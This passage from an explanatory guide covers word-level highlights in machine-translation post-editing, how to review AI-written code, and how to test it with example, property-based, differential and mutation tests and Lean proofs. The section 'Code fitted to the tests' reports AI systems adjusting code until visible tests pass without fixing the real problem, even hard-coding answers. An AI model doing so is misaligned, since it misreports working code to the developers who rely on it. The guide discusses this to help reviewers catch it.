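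People who can't judge the passage themselves gain even less from a highlight alone. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) tested four kinds of feedback on English speakers who had to decide whether a Spanish translation was safe to share. Highlights were the only kind that didn't significantly improve their decisions.

The translators may also have been right about most of their work. The inserted errors were serious and fairly clear-cut, while most highlights marked ordinary faults in the draft. Neither experiment found that highlights clearly improved the finished texts as a whole. Highlights may well help with a few dangerous errors but be a nuisance the rest of the time.

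### How accurate highlights need to be

Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, tried to find the accuracy at which highlights become useful. They measured accuracy as F1, which combines the share of marked words that are really wrong (precision) with the share of wrong words that the software marks (recall):

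F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Sixteen professional translators and one student post-edited 32 sentences between English and German. In some sentences, a real system with an F1 of 63.5% had marked suspected errors. For the rest, the researchers simulated better systems, with F1 scores of 75%, 85% and 95%, by adding mistakes to the correct marks. Participants rated the helpfulness of the four levels, from least to most accurate, at an average of 1.5, 3.25, 7 and 8 on a nine-point scale. They also worked faster as the highlights became more accurate, up to an F1 of 85%.

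Shenoy and colleagues conclude that highlights need an F1 of at least 80%. They didn't test 80%, which is halfway between a level that participants found unhelpful and one they found helpful. They also had no condition without highlights, so the experiment can't show at what F1 highlights become better than none. They judged the finished translations only by their closeness to a single reference translation. Since the simulated highlights were based on correct marks from the same dataset, following them would tend to bring a translation closer to that reference, whether or not it became more accurate.

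Current software seems far from 80%. In the test by Popov and colleagues, xCOMET had an F1 of 24.3% and the best combination of language models reached 52.1%. But the additional professional scored only 45.5%, because experts often disagree about what counts as an error. Measured by F1, even a good translator's highlights would fail the 80% test.

The scores from 2021 and 2026 aren't comparable because the older test checked each word separately, while the newer one accepted any overlap between a marked passage and an expert's mark. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) ranks xCOMET third of 13 systems when any overlap counts and eleventh when the passages must match exactly. Counting any overlap also rewards software for marking longer passages, which would give a post-editor more to read.

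Better drafts may make accurate highlighting harder. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) found that segment scores tracked real quality more closely for weaker translation systems than for the best one. If the same is true of highlights, they will be least reliable on the clean drafts where post-editors most need help.

A buyer would learn more from two separate figures than from F1: the share of serious errors that the software marks, and the number of false alarms per page. Marking more of the serious errors tends to produce more false alarms. In the Russian test, more than half of the marks by the best combination of language models matched nothing that the expert had marked. Hiding the marks that the software rates as minor would leave fewer marks on the page, but it would also hide some serious errors. GPT-5.4 marked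 74.7% of the severe errors, but only 61.3% if the marks it had rated as less serious were left out. The extra false alarms are probably worth accepting in a patient leaflet, but a post-editor working on a marketing text might reasonably turn the highlights off.

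## How to read AI-written code

Code reviewers are better at recognising a familiar fault than at noticing that something is missing. This matters for AI-written code, which tends to be short and tidy and can leave out a case without any line looking wrong. Experiments support telling reviewers what kind of fault to look for. They also support opening the riskiest file first, though less firmly. Writing down the expected behaviour before opening the code should also help, but this is based on practice and reasoning rather than experiments.

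### What reading finds

Most changes developers make after a review don't affect whether the program works. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, by Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, classified over 1,400 such changes in two projects. According to the summary in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), 75% concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and alter the code, and 25% concerned function. By contrast, 75.9% of reviews by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, were about function, according to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026). A reviewer can often suggest a clearer name from the changed lines alone, but finding a functional fault usually means working out how the whole change behaves.

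Nobody knows how many functional faults the reviewers missed, so the 25% is not a detection rate. To measure a detection rate, researchers have to plant faults. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) had 146 people review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years' professional experience. Each person's version contained one of two security flaws, both caused by accepting input without checking it. One version pasted the user's input into a database command, so an attacker could add their own commands (SQL injection). The other accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which worked to the user's advantage.

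In the first version, 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, but in the second only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. Programmers know from textbooks what SQL injection typically looks like, while a missing limit on a number leaves nothing on the screen to recognise. All reviewers were then told that the code contained a vulnerability, but not which one. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did, so 45 of the 66 reviewers (68%) missed it even after the warning.

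A second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), varied the instructions. The 160 lines of user-registration code wrote passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged passwords | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review as usual | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
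| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues describe prompted reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, one sentence of instruction raised the share found from 12% to 54%, which is still a very large effect. Some unprompted reviewers explained that they had been looking at structure and readability, or had assumed that someone else would assess security.

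Prompting reviewers to look for a vulnerability may also draw their attention away from other faults. The holiday code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found on their first reading. Nobody found it on the second, when they were looking for a vulnerability. It therefore seems safer to add a separate security reading than to devote the only reading to security.

### How AI-written code differs

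*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from each function's description. It covers 787,562 pairs, with the AI versions written by OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. Every model wrote functions with about half as many lines as the human ones and about half as much branching (points where the program chooses between actions, such as an "if"). The AI-written functions were also more alike in style than the human ones.

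The researchers then scanned both sets with software that flags suspicious patterns. Human code had more problems typical of old, much-altered projects, while AI code had more problems that were simple and repetitive, such as inputs that a function never uses. In Python and Java, AI code had more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand, human code had more high-severity warnings, so the AI-written parts of a C project are not necessarily the riskier ones.

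These warnings are unconfirmed, and scanning software can't detect that code wrongly excludes an order of exactly 50 euros from a shop's delivery threshold. The models were given only a description, while the human authors knew their projects, so some of the missing branches probably handled cases that the description didn't mention. AI-written code can miss cases in the same way when a developer types a one-line prompt, though less often if the AI system can read the rest of the project.

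Improta and colleagues also tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set chosen because they tend to cause problems. The scanners flagged defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. The tasks were unusually difficult, so these rates can't be applied to everyday code, but they show that the problems aren't confined to older models.

Fewer branches may just mean a neater solution, but they may also mean that the code doesn't handle a case such as an expired account or an empty file. The error is then missing code, so the reviewer has no faulty line to find.

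Code that passes its tests can also be hard to maintain. In *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark of AI edits to existing projects, about half of 483 results passed the hidden functional tests, but more than a quarter of those broke a requirement on code structure. Beller's reviewers mostly commented on maintainability, and such comments are still useful even if an AI system will make the next change.

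### Attention to generated code

An early experiment suggested that programmers look less closely at generated code. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) had students program Minesweeper, partly with GitHub Copilot and partly with a human partner. Eye tracking of 15 of them showed that they looked at each word or symbol for an average of 585 milliseconds with Copilot, compared with 696 when they typed alongside a human partner and 664 when they watched the partner type. Independent readers found the two kinds of code about equally readable.

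This result is now mostly of historical interest. The students were writing a program, not reviewing one, and Al Madi didn't measure how many faults they missed. In Khojah's study, professionals reviewing pull requests looked longer at passages labelled as AI-generated. Both findings may be right, because a programmer accepting a suggestion wants to get on with the task, whereas a reviewer has been asked to look for problems.

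### Why programmers say it is harder

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on a sample of 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads about code review from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers used them to build a theory, which therefore rests on opinions rather than measurements. Early adopters and companies selling tools are overrepresented in the sample, and AI systems may have written some of the texts.

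Reviewers commonly complain that nobody knows why the code is the way it is, so they have to work out the intention behind it before judging it. Some write that polished code makes them less suspicious, while others read every line because they distrust the system.

Spinellis (2026) gives another reason, also as an opinion, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. Programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand have to understand it first, but a reviewer can approve an AI-written change that passes its tests while wrongly believing they understand it.

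One complaint is that AI systems produce code faster than people can read it, so reviewers skim. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of AI agents' merged pull requests on GitHub that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 towards about 14% by early 2026. About 14% is the level for pull requests written by people. The fall is encouraging, but it doesn't show how closely reviewers read the code.

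### How much to review at once

Reviewers seem to do worse on large changes. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites experimental evidence that size and complexity lower review performance. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that each additional file lowered the odds of a given file receiving a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, the odds for a file in a twelve-file pull request are about 40% of those for a file in a two-file pull request. Neglect may not explain the whole drop, since large changes could also contain more trivial files that need no comment.

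Rahman and colleagues found that pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, but that size shouldn't become a target. They counted only files that someone changed again in the next pull request, and they treated any file in a bug-fixing change as having been faulty, though a developer may edit a sound file to repair a bug elsewhere.

*Code Review Comprehension* (2025) describes how ten experienced reviewers handled 25 real reviews. They mostly read small changes (up to about 176 changed lines in six files) from top to bottom. For larger changes, they split the review into parts or chose a reading order based on difficulty. One reviewer reported trusting the automated tests when a pull request was very large. This is risky with AI-written code because the same system may have written the tests.

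It's usually better to ask for smaller pull requests, each with one purpose, so that unrelated edits don't hide an important one. Splitting up finished work is tedious for a colleague, but a developer can have an AI system do it. The reviewer still needs to see how the parts fit together, because a permission check may be in one part and the function that relies on it in another.

### Which file to open first

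GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether file order affects which bugs reviewers find. It gave 106 participants a five-file change with one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped those two files for about half of them.

In one bug, the code gave a discount only to customers at membership levels 3 and 4, when level 2 should have received it too. When the file with this bug came first, 34 of 56 people found it (61%), compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The other bug was a missing "break" command, which made the program add a second shipping charge. When its file came first, 52% found it, compared with 43% when the file came last, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes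 and the last for 6.1. Yet most said afterwards that a file's position hadn't influenced them.

In Rahman and colleagues' GitHub data, files further down the list were only slightly more likely to need a later bug fix (61.5% at position 30 versus 56.7% at position 1). The experiment is better evidence of cause, but it showed a clear effect for only one bug.

A reviewer can start with the file where a mistake could do the most damage, such as the one that handles payments or permissions. This may just shift attention away from other files, so it makes sense only if some files matter more than others. Less important code, such as the code that sets a button's colour, can be reviewed later, when the reviewer is tired.

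### Checklists

In the 2022 experiment, security checklists didn't help reviewers significantly more than a plain instruction to look for security problems, even when the researchers had tailored the checklist to the code. A reviewer who knows where to look may still miss a problem if they don't know, for example, that MD5 is outdated.

*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of research, reports that checklists help with complex reviews but may make simpler ones worse. In one experiment, 67 professional Java developers in India, most of them inexperienced reviewers, reviewed a small change and two large ones. Some had an 18-item checklist, some had software that took them through the same items one piece of code at a time, and the rest had no guidance. The plain checklist seemed to help with the hardest change and the guided version with the small one. But on average, developers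 found only 12.5% of the faults in the small change and 2.4% of the ten in the hardest, which is about a quarter of a fault per developer. The evidence is thin because, with so few faults found, a few lucky finds could change which method looks best.

A short reminder to consider security is therefore easier to justify than a long form. Teams can still keep a list of mistakes from their own project, but they should remove items that never lead to a correction.

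### Asking for an explanation

The ten experienced reviewers in *Code Review Comprehension* relied heavily on the code's author. They used the pull request's title and description in 21 of 25 reviews, and five of them stressed the value of agreeing on the approach beforehand. These are observations of what experts do, so they don't show that explanations help reviewers find more faults.

The person to ask about AI-written code is the developer who submitted it. If the developer passes the question to the AI system, it generates a new explanation, which may sound convincing without giving the reason for the original choice. Spinellis cites research in which people overestimated how well they understood devices such as can openers, and suggests the same may apply to code. A smooth explanation is therefore weak evidence that the developer or the reviewer understands the change.

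It's more useful to ask the developer for a prediction, such as what happens if Ana tries to delete Ben's document. The developer has to commit to an answer, and either the developer or the person asking can check it by running the program.

### A missing ownership check

Suppose the request was "let users delete their documents", and an AI system wrote this function:

```python
def delete_document(document_id, user):
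    if not user.is_logged_in:
        raise PermissionError("Please log in")
    document = find_document(document_id)
    if document is None:
        raise NotFoundError("No such document")
    document.delete()
    write_log(f"{user.name} deleted document {document_id}")
```

The function blocks users who haven't logged in, then looks up the document. If the document doesn't exist, the function reports an error. Otherwise, it deletes the document and records who deleted it. The names are clear and each line does what it appears to do. But the function never checks who owns the document, so any logged-in user can delete someone else's if they know or guess its number.

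A reviewer who checks the function line by line will find each line correct. The login check even makes the function appear to handle permissions. A scanner that flags unused inputs won't catch the problem, because the function uses both of its inputs. A test in which Ana deletes her own document will also pass.

A reviewer could use the request to write down the expected behaviour before opening the code, then look for the lines that produce it.

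| Expected behaviour | Where the code does it |
|---|---|
| Owners can delete their own documents | `document.delete()` |
| Users can't delete other people's documents | nowhere |
| Visitors who aren't logged in can't delete anything | the first "if" |
| An unknown document number leads to an error message | the second "if" |

The gap in the second row shows the reviewer that a line is missing. The check may still exist elsewhere, for example if `find_document` returns only the current user's documents, so the reviewer has to open that function to find out. One participant in the 2022 experiment missed the outdated password protection after assuming that another part of the software could configure it.

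If there is no check, the reviewer can add a third "if" that compares the document's owner with the user before the deletion. From the list, the reviewer can also see that the request didn't specify whether an administrator may delete other people's documents.

The method works only if the reviewer thinks of the second row. For every action, it helps to ask who must not be able to do it, and for every input, which values the program should refuse. None of these experiments tested such a list. The closest evidence comes from the holiday code, which also lacked a check, in this case on a number. Most reviewers overlooked this even after a general warning, and a specific expectation might have helped them more.

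### A reading procedure

1. Write down the expected behaviour from the original request, including what the program must refuse to do. Do this before opening the code or reading the AI system's summary. This step rests on practice. The reviewers in *Code Review Comprehension* also formed expectations first and compared the code with them, though not necessarily in writing.

2. Look at the size of the change and ask for a split if it mixes several purposes or is too long to read attentively. Experiments support smaller changes in general, but not a particular limit.

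3. Open the file where a fault would do the most harm. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues supports reading important files early, although position clearly mattered for only one of its two bugs.

4. Find the lines responsible for each expected behaviour. Where there are none, search the surrounding program before reporting an omission. This step rests on reasoning and the example above.

5. Read the change again for security alone. Ask where each input comes from, who may trigger each action and what the program writes to its logs. The instruction to look for security problems has the strongest experimental support of anything in this list, but making it a separate reading is a precaution.

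6. Check whether the next person could change the code safely. Look for copied passages, unused inputs and functions that duplicate existing ones. The benchmark results show that tests can miss such problems, but not that this reading catches them.

7. Ask the developer to predict the result for any case that is still unclear, then run it. This rests on practice, but the program's output settles that particular case whether or not the explanation was convincing.

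## Testing AI-written code

A test can expose an error in a line that looks right, but it covers only the inputs someone tried, and it misleads if the expected result is wrong. Both limits matter more when the AI system that wrote the code also writes the tests.

### Why running code finds what reading misses

Suppose a payment app needs a function that splits a bill equally among several people. It works in cents, so every share has to be a whole number. An AI system writes this:

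```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, and the last line returns a list with the same share for each person. This looks like what was requested, so to notice the bug, a reviewer would have to think of an amount that doesn't divide evenly and work out the result. Running the function on 100 cents and 3 people gives 33, 33 and 33, which is one cent short.

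People reading code rely partly on names and familiar patterns, so they can miss errors that a test exposes by running the actual instructions. A test also takes almost no effort to repeat after every later change.

Code that has been run still needs to be read. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Comparing the Defect Reduction Benefits of Code Inspection and Test-Driven Development* (2011) describes an experiment in which computer science students completed the same assignment using code inspection, test-driven development (writing the tests before the code), both or neither. Inspection reduced defects more than test-driven development but cost more.

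### Example tests

Ordinary tests, called example tests, check one input against one expected result. Two natural examples for the bill are splitting 100 cents among 2 people, which should give 50 each, and among 4 people, which should give 25 each. The faulty function passes both tests. The tests also run every line of the function, so a coverage tool, which measures how much of the code the tests run, reports 100%.

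Example tests are quick to write, easy to read, and the best way to settle a particular case. Someone who writes a test for splitting 100 cents among three people has to decide that the answer is 34, 33 and 33, and therefore who pays the extra cent, which the request didn't specify.

Tests can't catch errors in cases they don't cover. For *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers had language models redo changes that developers had made to open-source projects, then compared 212 of the models' versions with the originals by hand. Some wrong changes passed because the test suite had no test for the relevant bug or feature. In some cases, the model had changed nothing at all, which would also pass a suite without the relevant test.

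### Static analysis

Static analysis software, such as the scanners that flag suspicious patterns, examines code without running it. One common kind, the type checker, compares how the code uses each value with the type the code declares for it. If the AI system had written `/` instead of `//`, each share would be 33.33… cents, and a type checker would report an error if the code declared that the function returns whole numbers.

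Static analysis covers every line, including those that no test runs, and takes seconds or minutes, so it makes sense to run it before anyone reads the code. But no general rule flags a cent lost in whole-number division, because dropping the remainder is normal there. A person also has to sort the warnings, because many are harmless.

### Property-based tests

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every valid input. For the bill, one such rule is that the shares add up to the total. The test needs a generator, which produces inputs, and a check of the rule. With Hypothesis, a Python library, it looks like this:

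```python
@given(st.integers(0, 100000), st.integers(1, 50))
def test_no_cent_lost(total, people):
    assert sum(split_bill(total, people)) == total
```

Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default, in this case bills of up to 100,000 cents and groups of 1 to 50 people. The faulty function fails almost immediately. For a large random bill and a random group size in that range, it loses at least one cent about 91% of the time. Both hand-picked examples were among the other 9%, because people tend to choose numbers that divide evenly. After a failure, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that still fails, such as 1 cent among 2 people.

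But the rule may be too weak, because a function that charges the first person 100 cents and the others nothing also passes. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example: a test that checks only whether a sorted list is in order will pass a sorting function that drops elements. The test for the bill needs two more rules, one requiring a share for each person and the other requiring that no two shares differ by more than a cent. Together, the three rules leave open only who pays the extra cents.

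The generator also limits what the test can find. This one never tries a group of zero people, for which the function crashes.

AI systems can write useful tests of this kind. Naziri and colleagues had a coding agent test ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and filed 180 bug reports. Others had independently reported 44 of these bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a response. The software's documentation stated the rules behind 78% of the tests, so the agent didn't have to infer those rules from the code.

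*PBT-Bench* (2026) planted bugs in 40 Python libraries. The best agent found 83% of them, while the combined results from all models and prompts covered 99.5%, so a second model may find bugs that the first one misses.

### Comparison with a trusted implementation

In differential testing, software runs a function and a slower or older version that is known to work on thousands of inputs, then reports any differences. A trusted version of the bill function could hand out the cents one at a time around the table. That would be slow for large bills, but it's easy to see that no cent gets lost. The two versions give different results when splitting 100 among 3 people.

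Comparing the outputs of two versions of a program is particularly useful when an AI system rewrites working code, because the old code supplies the expected results. This method finds errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it can't find a mistake that both versions share. It also reports harmless differences. For example, if an amount doesn't divide evenly and the new version gives the extra cent to the last person instead of the first, somebody has to decide whether that matters.

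*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of 257 Java bug fixes from an older dataset, all of which researchers had labelled correct. Comparison with the developers' own fixes raised doubts about 16 of them. Ten of the 16 had been mislabelled, and the other six were false alarms.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect bugs. A tool makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. If at least one test fails, the tests have detected the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived, and the tests could also miss a similar real bug.

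Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test could detect them. They don't count:

mutation score = mutants detected ÷ mutants that really behave differently

Here is a corrected bill function, which adds one cent to as many shares as there are cents left over:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = total // people
    left_over = total % people
    shares = [share] * people
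    for i in range(left_over):
        shares[i] += 1
    return shares
```

The table shows six mutants and whether two small test suites detect them.

| Change to the function | 100 among 2 and 4 | The same, plus 100 among 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies total and people instead of dividing | detected | detected |
| Adds two cents instead of one | missed | detected |
| Takes a cent away instead of adding one | missed | detected |
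| Hands out one extra cent too few | missed | detected |
| Gives all the extra cents to the first person | missed | missed |
| Calculates the remainder as total − share × people | same behaviour | same behaviour |

Five mutants behave differently from the original code. The smaller suite detects one of them, for a score of 20%, and the larger suite detects four, for a score of 80%. The larger suite runs every line but misses one mutant because splitting 100 cents among 3 people leaves only one extra cent, which goes to the first person in both versions. A test that splits 101 cents among 3 people, which should give 34, 34 and 33, detects this mutant and raises the score to 100%.

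A high score doesn't show that the code is correct. Someone could write a test that requires the original faulty function to return 33, 33 and 33 when it splits 100 among 3. That test would detect most changes to the function, but it would also fail as soon as anyone fixed the bug.

The main drawback of mutation testing is the computing time, because the tests may have to run again for every mutant. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, limits mutation to the files the AI system touched and takes a sample if the tests are slow. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing*, based on the work of more than 30,000 developers, suggests that aiming for a perfect score is "neither practical nor desirable".

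The list of survivors is more useful to a reviewer than the score because it shows specific changes that the tests would miss, and an AI system can often write tests to catch them. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had a model write tests for four Python modules, then gave it the survivors. The model's additional tests detected 78% of them on average (95% interval 59% to 94%). Another company's model detected about 18 percentage points more, but much of that difference came from a single run.

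*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports that coding agents' own tests detected 68.1% of 1,962 mutants in the code the agents had changed. The tests caught 73.2% of the mutants in code that the task needed, but only 31.2% in code that it didn't. Reviewers have good reason to ask for unneeded code to be removed, because the agent's tests probably check little of it.

### Mutation testing at Meta

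Meta first used language models to create a small number of mutants resembling past privacy faults, and tests to detect them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system produced 9,095 mutants from 10,795 classes (units of code) in late 2024. The system classified 4,660 of the mutants as behaving differently from the original code and wrote 571 new tests. Engineers at Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed. Of the 571 tests, 277 covered only lines that existing tests already covered, so a company that kept only tests that increased coverage would have discarded them.

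Those tests protect working code against future mistakes. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, applied the idea to changes that engineers were about to make. In the more successful of two versions, a language model infers the purpose of a change and lists ways it could go wrong. It adds these mistakes to copies of the old code, called mutants, and writes tests that pass on the old code but fail on the mutants. The system then runs the tests on the proposed change. A failure may mean that the engineer has made one of the predicted mistakes, or that the change was meant to alter the behaviour being tested.

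Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 generated tests. Over about six weeks, they contacted 41 engineers about suspicious test failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours in total, which is little time to spend on preventing four serious failures. This estimate excludes computing costs and the work of screening failures before contacting anyone. The figures also don't measure how many bugs the system missed.

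### Wrong patches that passed their tests

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, shows how often wrong code passes tests. An AI agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark counts the issue as solved if the patch passes a selection of the project's tests.

Wu and colleagues summarise an audit of 877 patches that had passed testing. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 of them (8%) were wrong. The auditors also compared the patches with the official fixes and flagged 260, most of which had passed the fuller tests. They examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, often because it wasn't clear what the program should do.

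*SWE-ABS* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the benchmark's tests, and the bill function shows both. Tests with 2 and 4 people never run the line that adds the extra cents. A test with 100 cents and 3 people runs that line but accepts a version that gives all the extra cents to the first person. The researchers wrote stronger tests, which rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests.

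Some of the rejected patches may be correct, since stronger tests can require behaviour that the issue didn't. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked at 55 patches to the web framework Django that they considered wrong, nearly all for failing the stronger tests. A language model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases and didn't require it in 32. The model's judgement isn't conclusive, but the 20% is a poor estimate of how many patches wouldn't work for users. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* makes the same criticism of tests taken from pull requests, which developers write to check one particular solution.

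Maintainers also reject code for reasons that tests don't cover. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the tests. This figure allows for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged.

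Some of these rejections were for poor style, while others were because the patch didn't solve the problem or broke other code. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a developer can respond to comments. The newest model was from 2025. METR's result shows that passing tests is not enough reason to merge a change, but it doesn't mean that half of the patches were faulty.

Reported test results are sometimes wrong. Wu and colleagues report that correcting the software that reads the test logs changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified. A reviewer should therefore check how many tests ran and whether any were skipped.

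### Tests that repeat the model's mistake

An AI system that treats equal shares as the only requirement for splitting a bill may also write a test that expects 33, 33 and 33. The reviewer then sees the code pass the test.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) used five language models to measure how writing tests after faulty code affects fault detection. The researchers collected faulty solutions to short programming tasks and had models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose.

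*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models shown buggy code wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct behavior and fewer that exposed it. Test coverage doesn't reveal this problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was a reasonable guide to how many bugs model-written tests would find when the tests were based on correct code, but not when they were based on buggy code.

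*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) found AI-written tests broadly comparable to human-written ones by four measures, including mutation testing. But even a well-made test won't catch an error caused by a misunderstanding that the test's author shares with the code's author.

A simple precaution is to have the AI system write the tests from the original request, in a separate session, before any code exists. Someone still has to check the tests' expected results. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that tests based on a written description of the intended behaviour found more faults, but not enough for developers to rely on them without checking.

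### Code fitted to the tests

An AI system that sees a failing test can change the code until the test passes without fixing the general problem. In an extreme case, it could add a line that returns 34, 33 and 33 whenever the input is 100 and 3. Usually the flaw is less obvious, and the code handles the tested cases but not similar ones.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which a system repaired code using AI-written tests, and researchers checked the result with hidden tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the first patches passed the AI-written tests, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden ones. After the system used the test results to revise its patches, 251 passed the AI-written tests, but 64 of those (25.5%) failed the hidden ones. The revisions therefore produced a net increase of 22 patches that passed the AI-written tests, made up of 8 that also passed the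 hidden tests and 14 that failed them. GPT-4o's results were similar.

The revisions increased the number of correct patches, so there is no reason to stop AI systems from using test results. But passing a test is weaker evidence that the code works if the system has already used that test to revise the code. A team can hide a few tests from the system and run them only when the code is finished. If the system then uses a failed hidden test to repair the code, the team needs a new one.

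### Reviewing tests before code

Reviewers often neglect tests. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) cites earlier research in which test files were as likely to contain defects as the rest of the code but received much less discussion in review.

One remedy is to read the tests first. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019) had 92 people, mostly experienced developers, review small changes to a Java game. The researchers had planted most of the bugs, along with maintainability problems such as misleading names. One group saw the tests first, another saw the production code (the program itself) first, and a third saw only the production code.

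| Shown first | Bugs found in code | Maintainability problems found in code | Bugs found in tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 28% | 8% | 40% | 7 min 11 s |
| Production code | 33% | 21% | 17% | 6 min 27 s |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | not shown | 5 min 29 s |

Participants who read the tests first found more than twice the share of test bugs, but fewer maintainability problems in the code. The difference in production bugs found (28% against 33%) was not significant. As in the experiment on file order, people found more in what they saw first, so reading the tests first mainly shifts attention from the code to the tests.

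That shift is probably worthwhile when an AI system wrote both parts, because a wrong test can hide a bug in the program. The developers in the experiment reviewed human-written code, though, and even those who started with the tests missed 60% of the test bugs. Reading the tests first could also lead a reviewer to accept the model's interpretation, so it's better to list the expected behaviours before reading them.

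### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every valid input, which no number of tests can do for a bill of any size. A developer states what the function should do as a theorem, and a person or an AI system writes a proof. A proof checker then verifies every step. In Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, the rule that no cent gets lost looks like this:

```lean
theorem shares_add_up (total people : Nat) (h : 0 < people) :
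    (splitBill total people).sum = total
```

`Nat` means a whole number from zero upwards, and `h` is the condition that there is at least one person. The last line states that the shares add up to the total. If Lean accepts a complete proof, this holds for every bill and every group, and nobody has to read the proof, even if it is long or a machine wrote it.

A person still has to read the theorem. This one also holds for a function that charges the first person the whole bill. A developer might try to prevent that by adding a condition that the first share minus the last is at most 1. But Lean defines 0 − 100 as 0 for natural numbers, so shares of 0, 0 and 100 would satisfy the new condition. The reader has to know such conventions and check the definitions behind every name in the theorem, including `splitBill`.

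A theorem is also useless if its conditions contradict each other, for example by requiring both more than zero people and exactly zero people, because it then holds for any function. The reviewer can check for this by confirming that an ordinary case, such as a bill of 100 split among 3 people, meets the conditions. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, which produces a warning, or add unproved assumptions. The reviewer can look for both with the command `#print axioms`, which lists what a theorem relies on.

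The proof applies to the function written in Lean. If the app runs a Python version, the developer still has to show that it matches the Lean version, perhaps by differential testing. The theorem also covers only what someone stated, so it doesn't settle who should pay the extra cent or whether the app charges the right customers.

Proving code correct is most useful where the theorem to be proved is much shorter and clearer than the code, as with sorting, file compression or the arithmetic of payments. It's of little use for a page layout, where a precise statement of what looks good would be harder to write than the code.

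### Which tests a person should write or read

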